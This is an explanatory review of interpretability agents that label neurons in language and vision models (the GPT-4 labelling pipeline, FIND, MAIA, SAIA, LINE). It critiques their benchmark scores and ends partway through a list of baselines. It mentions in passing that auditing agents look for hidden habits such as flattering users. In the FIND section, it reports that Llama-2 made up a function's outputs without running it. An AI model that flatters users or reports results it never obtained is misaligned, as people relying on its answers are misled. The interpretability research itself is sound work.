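# Interpretability Agents Built on General Language and Multimodal Models

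## What an interpretability agent is and what would count as replacing part of it

Interpretability research tries to work out what trained neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. For most of the field's history, people have done this by hand, one network component at a time. An interpretability agent is an AI system that takes over some of this work. It chooses and runs experiments on another model, revises its hypotheses as results arrive, and reports an explanation. An auditing agent is an interpretability agent that looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as a habit of flattering users.

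The model under investigation is the target model. A pretrained model called the backbone directs the agent by reading results, proposing hypotheses and picking the next experiment. The scaffold is the ordinary code and prompts around the backbone that fix the order of steps, call tools and store results. The backbone has usually been a general model, meaning a model trained on broad data that can take on many unrelated tasks when asked, such as GPT-4. The fact that general models can do this work does not show that they are necessary for it. This matters in practice because one explaining model can carry the same systematic error into everything it labels, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

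### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result, which is its activation on that input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of its neurons has one activation per token. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

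Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so researchers often study features instead. A feature is a pattern of activation across many neurons that corresponds to a concept and influences what the model does with that concept. Most methods assume that the pattern is a direction in activation space, an assumption Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

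Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and later layers read the result. Blocks of neurons transform the information in the stream at a single token, while attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens in view and copies in information from those with high weights.

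A circuit is a set of such components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. A standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one head writes information about the previous token into each position, so the position of C contains information about B. A second head, at the final B, finds that information and raises the probability that C comes next.

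An explanation of a neuron is a claim that can be false. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions of this claim. The observational version is that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit the description. The causal version is that the model uses the neuron for the described concept, so changing the neuron's activation changes outputs that depend on that concept. A description can pass the observational test and fail the causal one, because a network may encode information that it never uses.

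Researchers test such claims with a few standard tools. Top-activating examples are the inputs in a large dataset on which a neuron or feature reaches its highest values. The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to the residual stream partway through the network, which shows what next token the model would predict if it stopped there. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a different input and measures how much the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Each direction is a candidate feature. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see what the model does more of. All five are white-box tools because they read or change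 the target model's internals, whereas black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

### Labels from activation records

In 2022 a group at MIT CSAIL published MILAN, a procedure that labels neurons with free-form descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did the same for a language model at a much larger scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

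The method had three steps. First, GPT-4 received excerpts on which the neuron was active and wrote a short description of the neuron. According to EleutherAI, the excerpts were laid out with one token per line and its activation beside it. Second, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of excerpts. Third, the description was scored by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is a one-shot pipeline, in which a model receives a fixed set of experimental results and writes an explanation without running further experiments.

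According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, more than 1,000 neurons got descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also did worse than human labellers. Stronger explaining models got higher average scores, and scores rose when GPT-4, instead of stopping at its first description, listed possible counterexamples and revised the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Even the revised descriptions covered only the inputs that activate a neuron. OpenAI give the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. Its description would be the same in either case.

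Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that, by their count, scored 0.8 or above. For each one, they built sentences containing words that fit the description and collected other sentences on which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the sentences that fit (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the sentences on which the neurons were active (recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday evening but not in one about Thursday.

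High scores did little to rule out wrong labels, because the scoring set held only five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half the label is wrong, but scoring reveals the error only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, scoring will catch the mistake about once in 2,000 attempts.

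The labels did worse on the causal test. Huang and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation between inputs while the model completed prompts such as "The year after Y is", and found no evidence that the neurons mediated the concepts in their labels. This may be partly because some neurons have no clean description for a human or a model to find. They also doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis.

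Meanwhile, the cost of labelling fell. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an openly released general model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### The first agent and the FIND benchmark

A one-shot labeller cannot test whether the label "2001" is wrong. The agent in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) could run such tests. It was a language model with one command, which ran an unknown function on inputs the model chose. The agent had no access to internals.

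The FIND benchmark scores the agent on more than 2,000 functions with known answers. A thousand work on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Some return a value for how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, and others apply a mapping with an exception, such as matching countries to their capitals except on one continent. Another language model, Vicuna-13B, computes this last group of functions by following instructions.

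In one complete run, which shows the method at its best, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 first tested *cat*, *dog*, *fish*, *tree*, *car* and *house*, and only *car* scored high, at 0.98. In a second batch, *bicycle* scored 0.41 and *airplane* almost nothing. GPT-4 then tried other vehicles, and *bus* scored 0.98, *train* 0.13 and *boat* near zero. After a last round with *motorcycle*, *scooter*, *helicopter*, *submarine* and *spaceship*, it settled on ground transportation vehicles, which is correct except that it includes trains.

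In one numeric run, GPT-4 chose a sensible experiment but misread the result. The function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7. GPT-4 sampled every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0, although it had earlier measured a value of 9.7 at *x* = 0.

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues attributed much of this to narrow search. The models tended to start by testing words like *apple*, *dog* and *car*, which reveal nothing about a function tuned to *The New York Times* or to arachnids. Llama-2, the weakest backbone they tried, often made up a function's outputs without running it. Because every FIND function is a stand-in, success on FIND did not show how well an agent would do on components of a trained network. The same group took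 up that question in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) with MAIA, an agent with image tools for studying vision models.

### An investigation in eight steps

To ask which parts of an agent a simpler tool could replace, we need a list of its parts. We divide an investigation into eight steps and illustrate them with an invented example, in which an agent studies neuron 2,210 in the fourteenth layer of a small language model that answers customer complaints.

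1. *Choosing the question.* The model apologises too much. Neuron 2,210 is active in many of the apologetic replies, so the investigator asks what it responds to.
2. *Proposing hypotheses.* Its top-activating examples are nearly all complaints about delayed flights. Air travel, delay and complaint all fit.
3. *Choosing the experiment.* The investigator decides to compare sentences in which the three come apart: travel without delay, delay without travel, complaint with neither.
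4. *Producing test inputs.* "Our plane landed early." "The parcel came nine days late." "The soup was cold." Then twenty more of each kind, and a few sentences with *late* in the sense of *dead*.
5. *Measuring.* Code runs the model on every sentence and records the activations. The three sentences give 0.1, 6.3 and 0.2.
6. *Reading results.* Delay survives. The sentences about the late Queen Victoria score zero, so the neuron does not simply respond to the word.
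7. *Checking the explanation.* Fresh text that played no part in forming the hypothesis turns up a surprise: the neuron is also active on "certificate expired" in error logs. A patching test follows. With the activation from "The parcel came on time" swapped in, the probability that the model says "sorry" falls from 0.30 to 0.27.
8. *Writing the report.* The neuron responds to lateness and expiry and has a small effect on apologies, so most of the cause lies elsewhere. The report includes the sentences, so that others can repeat the tests.

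The steps from hypothesis to reading usually repeat several times, and in an agent the backbone decides when to repeat them. In the pipeline of Bills and colleagues, the designers chose the question and the experiment for all 307,200 neurons in advance, a text corpus supplied the inputs, and GPT-4 only read, described and predicted. In the FIND agent, GPT-4 also chose the experiments and wrote the inputs, but the benchmark still performed the final check.

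Barez and colleagues instead divide the work into five stages (discovery, prioritisation, explanation, validation, synthesis) and give people a role in each, from defining the scope to interpreting the findings. Barez's research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, continues past the explanation to a permanent edit of the target, with a language-model agent choosing the tools. The eight-step version needs finer divisions in the middle because choosing an experiment and writing its test sentences are very different tasks to automate.

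Replacing part of an agent means using a different component for one step, keeping the other steps the same, and getting equally good explanations of the same targets. A fixed rule written by people can count as a replacement, but not if they have to write a new rule for each target.

### Narrow in role, narrow in capability

A component can be narrow in role or narrow in capability, and one step of the audit by Huang and colleagues used both kinds. They had to decide many times whether a given string fitted a given description. For most descriptions they used GPT-3.5, which was narrow in role because it did one step of the work, whatever else it could do. But GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them, so it made mistakes on descriptions about spelling. For those, the researchers wrote a short pattern-matching program, which was narrow in capability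 because it could do little besides that check.

Only the program shows that the step can be done without a general model. Giving GPT-3.5 a small job shows that the step can be separated from the rest, but the system still contains a general model and has that model's running costs and errors. The program handled only spelling, and no known pattern matches a category of meaning such as "words of praise".

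### Three versions of the general-model requirement

The claim that automated investigation needs a general model comes in three versions, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The directing version is the claim that a general model must choose the hypotheses and the experiments. A fixed loop, which repeats the same steps in an order set by its designers, would refute this claim if it matched an agent on the same targets. The loop could still call a general model to write descriptions.

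The one-step version holds only that a general model must fill at least one of the eight steps. Refuting it requires a complete system that uses no general model, and only parts of such a system exist. One is ACDC, a circuit-finding algorithm that Barez and colleagues describe. It works backwards through a network from its output, patches each connection in turn and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold, all without a language model. But ACDC returns a diagram of the circuit, and someone still has to explain what the circuit does.

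The autonomy version requires part of the system to choose the next experiment based on the last result, but that part need not be general. A small program trained only to pick informative test words would satisfy it. A one-shot pipeline would not, even if built on the largest model available, because it doesn't use results to choose further experiments.

People confuse these versions because the best-known agents are broad, large and autonomous at once. The three properties can occur separately, so each needs its own comparison. A test of autonomy would keep the model and the starting evidence the same and vary only whether the model may run more experiments. A test of size would keep the procedure and the training the same and vary the number of parameters. A test of breadth would keep the size and the procedure the same and replace a broadly trained model with one trained only on the task.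 The scores that Schwettmann and colleagues report on FIND's word-level functions allow rough comparisons for autonomy and size. A judge model picked which of three examples matched each description, so guessing would score about 0.33.

| Backbone | Concepts: one-shot | Concepts: agent | Concepts: agent given examples | Relations: one-shot | Relations: agent | Relations: agent given examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
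| Llama-2 13B | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

With GPT-4, the unaided agent scored 0.56 on hidden concepts, against 0.89 for the one-shot procedure. This is not a fair test of autonomy, because the one-shot procedure received ten example inputs, two of them relevant, from a list that people had written for each function, while the agent had to find relevant words by itself. It is fairer to compare the one-shot procedure with the agent that started from the same ten examples. With GPT-4, freedom to experiment then added nothing on concepts and 0.18 on relations. With the smaller Llama-2, it added 0.04 on concepts and lost 0.03 on relations. GPT-4's gain on relations was the only large one; for all other combinations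 of backbone and function, the change ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of letting the agent choose its data, because the agent also gathered more of it. A stricter comparison would give the one-shot procedure the same number of measurements.

The two Llama-2 models offer the closest to a controlled comparison of model size. The larger has five times as many parameters, and their scores differ by a few hundredths in most columns. GPT-4 did far better than either, but it differs from them in both training and scale, so we can't tell from the table which difference mattered.

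The table provides no evidence about breadth, since all four backbones are general models. The judge comes closer to providing some, because specialised training helped it beat a stronger general model at the checking step. Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B on the matching task, and it then matched true descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4 did. But the judge began as a general language model, and that earlier training may be why it can handle words like *arachnology*. The same doubt applies to the explainer models that researchers have since trained for single steps. Settling the question would require a model of equal size trained on the matching task from scratch, which the FIND experiments did not include.

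## MAIA: an agent that explains neurons in vision models

MAIA applied the method of the FIND agent to neurons in trained vision models. It was built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. Rott Shaham and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. GPT-4V and the image generators that MAIA used are now several generations old, so its 2024 scores are not an estimate of what such an agent could do today.

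A neuron in a vision model works much like one in a language model, except that its input is a picture. It usually has a separate activation for each region of the picture, so researchers can see where it responds as well as how strongly.

### How MAIA runs an experiment

GPT-4V receives a task, such as describing a particular neuron, and documentation for a small programming library. It replies with a Python function, and the scaffold runs it and returns the resulting numbers and pictures. GPT-4V then writes another function or gives its answer.

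The library has two classes, which are bundles of related functions. The System class gives access to the target. Once GPT-4V has specified a model, a layer and a neuron, it can submit any list of images and get back the neuron's highest activation on each. It also gets a copy of each image, darkened except for the region that activated the neuron most. The Tools class contains functions for finding, making and describing images.

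| Tool | What it does | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset exemplars | Finds the 15 images with the highest activations | Code and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs |
| Image generation | Draws a picture from a written prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Image editing | Changes a picture according to a written instruction | InstructPix2Pix |
| Image description | Describes the highlighted region of each picture | A new instance of GPT-4V |
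| Image summary | Describes what a group of pictures has in common | A new instance of GPT-4V |
| Experiment log | Keeps results for later rounds | Code |

The new instances of GPT-4V are not given the earlier experiments or the current hypotheses. Rott Shaham and colleagues added these instances because a model that already favours an explanation may interpret an ambiguous picture as support for it. The log matters because GPT-4V can't return to results it did not store.

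GPT-4V does four of the eight steps of an investigation alone: it proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments, reads results and writes the report. A person chooses the question, and code does the measuring. To produce inputs, GPT-4V writes prompts and the image models generate images from them. The image models are narrow in capability, although they can draw a very wide range of subjects. MAIA has no separate step for checking an explanation on fresh inputs, so the run ends when GPT-4V is confident.

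The written instructions also direct part of the research, requiring GPT-4V to work out what the activating images have in common, list several hypotheses, and test all of them with a variety of tools. A comparison between MAIA and a one-shot labeller therefore tests GPT-4V together with this human-written research routine.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a run on one neuron. The exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. GPT-4V proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Formal portraits tend to contain all three, so the exemplars were not enough to tell which was correct, and GPT-4V generated and edited pictures to test each possibility separately. In one test, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rose. The chin and the expression were already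 in the picture, so the result suggested that the neuron responded to neckwear.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the neuron's response depended on the wearer. At the end of a run, GPT-4V returns a full description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, GPT-4V is instructed to give all of them, joined by "OR".

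### Scores on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of three networks: ResNet-152, trained to classify ImageNet photographs; DINO, trained on images without labels; and CLIP's image encoder, trained to match images with captions. MAIA and a baseline, MILAN, each labelled all 300 neurons. MILAN is a captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons, and it writes a label from a neuron's exemplars in one pass.

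Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons. They received the same instructions and library as MAIA and wrote their own programs. They took a median of seven rounds per neuron, and as many as 39 on the harder ones.

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the test measured how well each label predicted activations on new pictures:

1. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. The labels from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert together gave 42 prompts per neuron.
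2. Another instance of GPT-4 took each label and picked the seven prompts from the whole pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst.
3. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, drew the pictures.
4. Code measured the neuron's average activation on the matching pictures and on the unrelated ones.

Pooling the prompts penalises incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one label mentions only trains. A prompt about dogs, written for a competing label, may be grouped with the unrelated pictures for the incomplete label and still produce a high activation.

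Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on all three networks and were often about as good as the experts'. The scores by layer in their April 2024 preprint are less even. The table shows the average activation on matching pictures minus the average on unrelated ones, for seven of the 15 layers.

| Network and layer | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
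| ResNet-152, block 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| DINO, layer 11 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.88 |
| CLIP, block 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

Most of MAIA's lead over MILAN comes from three late layers: the last block of ResNet-152, the last block of CLIP and layer 9 of DINO. In every other layer, their scores differ by about half a unit or less. The experts matched MAIA on CLIP's last block but scored well above it in all three DINO layers shown. The experts' averages are rough because they cover only a quarter of the neurons tested in each layer, or five to ten neurons per layer.

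In the early blocks of ResNet-152 and CLIP, even the experts' labels failed to predict which pictures would activate the neurons. The labels may have been wrong, or these neurons may respond to textures and edges that a written prompt can't control.

Like MAIA, the test relied on a general model, since GPT-4 wrote the prompts and matched them to labels. The pool contains only pictures based on the labels, so if every label misses what the neuron responds to, the pool may contain nothing that activates it, and the test won't reveal the omission. Rott Shaham and colleagues accept that their method mainly distinguishes between labelling procedures. GPT-4 may also work better with labels phrased by GPT-4V, a closely related model, than with MILAN's captions. The scores therefore support a ranking of the methods more than a claim about MAIA's accuracy, and the ranking itself needs to be checked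 without GPT-4.

### Synthetic neurons with known answers

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran such a check with 85 synthetic neurons. They built the neurons from Grounded DINO, which finds objects named in a text prompt, and SAM, which outlines them. A synthetic neuron for tails returns Grounded DINO's confidence that a picture contains a tail. About half respond to a single concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

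The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each comparison, ten of them saw the true label with two descriptions and chose the description closer to the label. For the label "tail", one pair was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The judges preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of trials, MAIA to the experts in 53%, and the experts to MILAN in 83%.

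MAIA's win over MILAN agrees with the GPT-4 test, but its result against the experts is close to a tie. The experts labelled a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, so ten judges give roughly 210 choices. Even if every choice were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.07, so the paper's ±0.001 is far too narrow. The experts also beat MILAN more often than MAIA did, so they may still have been better overall.

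The synthetic neurons are easier to name than many real ones, because each responds to something a detector can find from a written phrase. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that real neurons may detect edges, or a spoke pattern common to flower petals and bicycle wheels. The synthetic set could not include such neurons, so it doesn't measure MAIA's accuracy on them.

### What the tool ablation tested

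Rott Shaham and colleagues ran ablations to find out how much exemplars and generated images each contribute to MAIA, removing one at a time. Both versions did worse on average than the full system.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, which improved the results overall. In their preprint, the average activation on matching pictures rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but fell slightly for DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88. Generated images mattered more for some networks than for others. With exemplars alone, the average was 3.53 for ResNet-152, almost the same as with Stable Diffusion, but only 2.34 for CLIP.

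Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the agent is limited by its tools rather than by its ability to use them. The gain from DALL-E 3 supports the claim that tools limit the agent, but it does not rule out ability as another limit. Every condition used GPT-4V as the backbone, and a stronger backbone might have raised the scores just as much. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring method, because DALL-E 3 generated the test images, and an agent that had experimented with DALL-E 3 images had practiced on the same kind.

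The backbone has received less attention. The conference paper mentions that freely available models performed much worse than GPT-4V as the backbone, and *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a compact version of MAIA for local models that stops after 25 rounds. These are all general models, so comparing them doesn't show whether breadth matters.

### Removing units that respond to backgrounds

A second experiment tested whether MAIA's judgements were useful for changing a network. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, to recognise four dog breeds in a synthetic dataset called Spawrious. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared with a particular background, such as snow or jungle. The test pictures changed these pairings, so a network that had learned to recognise snow instead of the dog would make mistakes. The original network scored 0.731 on the test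 pictures.

The researchers first used L1 regularisation to narrow the 512 units in the final layer to 50. This standard method fits a classifier by minimising its error plus a penalty, *λ* Σ|*wᵢ*|, where *wᵢ* is the weight on unit *i*. A larger *λ* forces more weights to exactly zero, and the researchers kept the units with non-zero weights.

MAIA then investigated each of the 50 units to decide whether the unit responded to one breed in all settings or was spurious, meaning it responded to several breeds or depended on something other than the dog. MAIA kept 22 units, and the researchers fitted a new classifier on those.

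| Selection method | Units | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| L1 | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| L1 | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| MILAN | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| MILAN's procedure with GPT-4V | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| L1 with tuned *λ* | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| L1 | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

MAIA had the best result without balanced data, meaning pictures in which breed and background are uncorrelated. But L1 did better with the same number of units when it had a balanced set of only 320 pictures. An agent is therefore most useful here when balanced pictures are hard to obtain.

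The two GPT-4V rows offer a rough test of whether autonomy helps. GPT-4V's selection was no better than a random one when it was given only exemplars collected in advance, but its accuracy rose to 0.837 when it could run experiments. MILAN's specialised captioner also beat GPT-4V, by 0.786 to 0.690, when neither could experiment. On this task, general training was no advantage in a single pass, while being able to experiment seems to have helped a great deal. The evidence is thin because it comes from one network and one dataset, and because MAIA also had different instructions and extra measurements.

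MAIA also had help from its instructions, which Rott Shaham and colleagues reproduce in full. The instructions name the four breeds and five backgrounds, define a spurious unit, and tell MAIA to answer "spurious" when unsure. They do not include which breed went with which background, but a person had already supplied the main hypothesis, that units might respond to backgrounds. A fixed loop could have tested that by generating images of every breed against every background, which takes 20 prompts, and measuring each unit's response to them. The experiment did not compare MAIA with such a loop, so it does not show that an agent was necessary.

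The image generator also suited the task unusually well, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 had produced the Spawrious images and MAIA generated its test images with v1.5. If the training data were photographs, the generated images might resemble it less closely.

In a more open-ended trial, MAIA looked for biases in whole classes of ResNet-152. In an example from MIT CSAIL, MAIA found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black Labradors. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this work exploratory and report only broad categories of failure, without scoring how many real biases MAIA found or missed.

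### How MAIA goes wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision. Some of its errors come from the image tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion did poorly on requests such as a flagpole without a flag. MAIA's instructions therefore call for replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals, but mistakes remained. When an edit fails, MAIA still receives an accurate activation, but for the wrong image. Unless GPT-4V notices the error, it will treat that activation as evidence about its hypothesis.

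Other errors come from the backbone's reasoning. MAIA sometimes shows confirmation bias or draws conclusions from very few examples. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more strongly than any exemplar. It then stopped and gave a label specific to that picture, without checking whether the neuron was responding to something more general.

The instructions may encourage this error because they tell GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. A low activation can be just as informative. For example, if the neuron does not activate on an underwater scene without fish, then water alone is not the cause. Rott Shaham and colleagues did not test a different instruction, so it is unknown how much of the problem comes from the prompt and how much from GPT-4V.

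### A successor that checks its own conclusions

MAIA tends to stop too early, and a compulsory check could help. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, a group that overlaps with MAIA's researchers, built one into a successor called SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). SAIA looks for visual attributes that a classifier relies on, such as flowers in pictures of vases. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and uses tools similar to MAIA's.

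SAIA first experiments as MAIA does until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model instance then writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty pictures are meant to contain the target object, but only the first ten are meant to contain the suspected attribute. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close together, SAIA receives the results, along with its earlier conclusion presented as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", and starts another round of experiments.

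In one example, SAIA first concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. In the check, pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. The limit is ten, and a run of all ten costs about $3.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers with known dependencies. Each combines an object detector with a second model that detects the attribute the score depends on. For example, one gives its normal score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird anywhere else. The 18 kinds of dependency include colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

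SAIA's explanations predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of three baselines. The main baseline was a MAIA-style agent with the same backbone and tools as SAIA but no self-check. The second ran ten such agents and kept the explanation that best predicted the classifier's scores, to test whether repeated attempts would work as well as self-checking. The third wrote its explanation from exemplars in one pass, as MILAN does.

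This measure somewhat favours SAIA because it closely resembles the check SAIA uses to decide when to stop. But the ten-agent baseline also chose its answer by that measure and still did worse, so selection alone does not explain the result. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the true dependency. When the dependency was strong, GPT-4 preferred SAIA by a modest margin, in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the baseline.

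Li and colleagues made ten more classifiers that each depended on two attributes. The difference between the agents was larger on these, though ten is a very small number of cases. Five classifiers required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five accepted either attribute, and SAIA identified both in only one. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both attributes in any of the ten. For the classifier that accepted wooden benches or benches on beaches, SAIA concluded that it detected traditional park benches in natural settings.

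These comparisons bear on the directing version of the general-model requirement. The backbone was the same with and without the check, so the improvement came from a procedure people designed: write 20 prompts, measure the scores, and continue if the groups are too close. A fixed rule, instead of the backbone, can therefore determine at least in part whether the agent keeps investigating. General models still wrote the prompts and chose the experiments, so the result does not show that a fixed loop could replace the whole agent.

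The check also gives SAIA another chance to detect bad images. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, so the generator produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the images.

SAIA also reported that two models people use had such dependencies. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Real photographs strongly supported the pedestrian finding, with YOLOv8's average score at 0.49 when there was a crosswalk and 0.07 when there wasn't. CLIP's average scores for teachers were 0.25 with a classroom background and 0.23 without one, a smaller difference than on generated pictures (0.22 and 0.17). The teacher finding may therefore depend partly on how the image generator draws classrooms.

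SAIA did worse when a dependency contradicted common associations, such as an apron detector that favoured men. Li and colleagues think the backbone model's learned associations probably limited the hypotheses SAIA considered. Broad training may help an agent propose likely explanations but make it less able to propose unusual ones. The image generator can have the same bias. When prompted for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man.

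## Labelling vision neurons with fixed procedures and smaller models

SAIA uses a fixed rule only to decide when to stop, whereas *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of every step. LINE runs the same short loop on every vision neuron to name what it responds to. Instead of GPT-4V, which MAIA uses, LINE uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters that cannot process images.

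### How LINE works

LINE uses a neuron's activations but not the target model's weights. Before the loop starts, code runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the target and ranks the classes by the neuron's average activation. The five best class names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard. Ten rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. Llama reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept, in one to three words.
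2. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, draws five pictures of the concept with random lighting and camera angles.
3. The target model processes the pictures, and code records the neuron's activation on each.
4. Code averages the activations and adds the concept to the scoreboard.

The score of a concept *t* is the mean activation over its *n* pictures,

*s*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *aᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the neuron's activation on picture *i* and *n* is 5. After the tenth round, Llama receives the three best concepts and proposes one that covers them all, which code scores in the same way. LINE then returns whichever concept has the highest score.

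Llama chooses each new concept based on earlier scores, so LINE keeps a little of MAIA's autonomy. However, Llama cannot edit a picture, add a control or stop early. As with MAIA, people wrote part of the reasoning into the prompt, which contains four solved examples. In one, a football, a ladybird, dice and a dalmatian lead to "polka dots".

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for neuron 1255 in the last pooled layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify scenes from Places365, a large collection of photographs of places. The scoreboard began with pool table at 0.88, dumbbell at 0.72 and barbell at 0.62. Chocolate sauce, one of the random entries, scored 0.06.

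In the first round, Llama proposed parallel bars, which was already on the scoreboard at 0.35. It next guessed that the top objects shared a flat surface, but that concept scored only 0.11. The prompt forbids Llama from repeating its own proposals, so in the third round it looked for another common feature, chose weights and proposed weightlifting. That scored 1.46, far higher than any concept in the remaining seven rounds. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

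In three of the ten rounds, Llama proposed concepts from the starting list, because the ban covers only its own earlier proposals. The label also doesn't account for pool tables, which activated the neuron more than dumbbells did. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop keeps following the best-scoring path and can miss a neuron's other meanings. The neuron may also respond to a kind of room, since a games room or a home gym might hold both objects. Pictures of an empty gym would help test this, but the loop has no step for such controls.

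Choosing the label by highest mean activation can also produce a strange description. For one of the top five features behind a ResNet-50's "jeep" class, LINE gave the label "european fire salamander", while DEXTER, which tunes image prompts using the target's gradients, gave "truck". A salamander may well activate the feature strongly, but "truck" seems likelier to explain why the network uses the feature to recognise jeeps.

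### LINE against labellers that work in one pass

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three methods that do not go back for more evidence:

- INVERT searches a labelled image collection for the class name that best separates the images that activate the neuron from the rest. It can also combine names with "and" or "or", but here it used single names. It needs human labels and no pretrained language or image model.
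- CLIP-Dissect replaces the human labels with CLIP's estimates of how well each word in a preset list fits each image. It picks the word whose pattern best matches the neuron's. The list here held 20,000 common English words.
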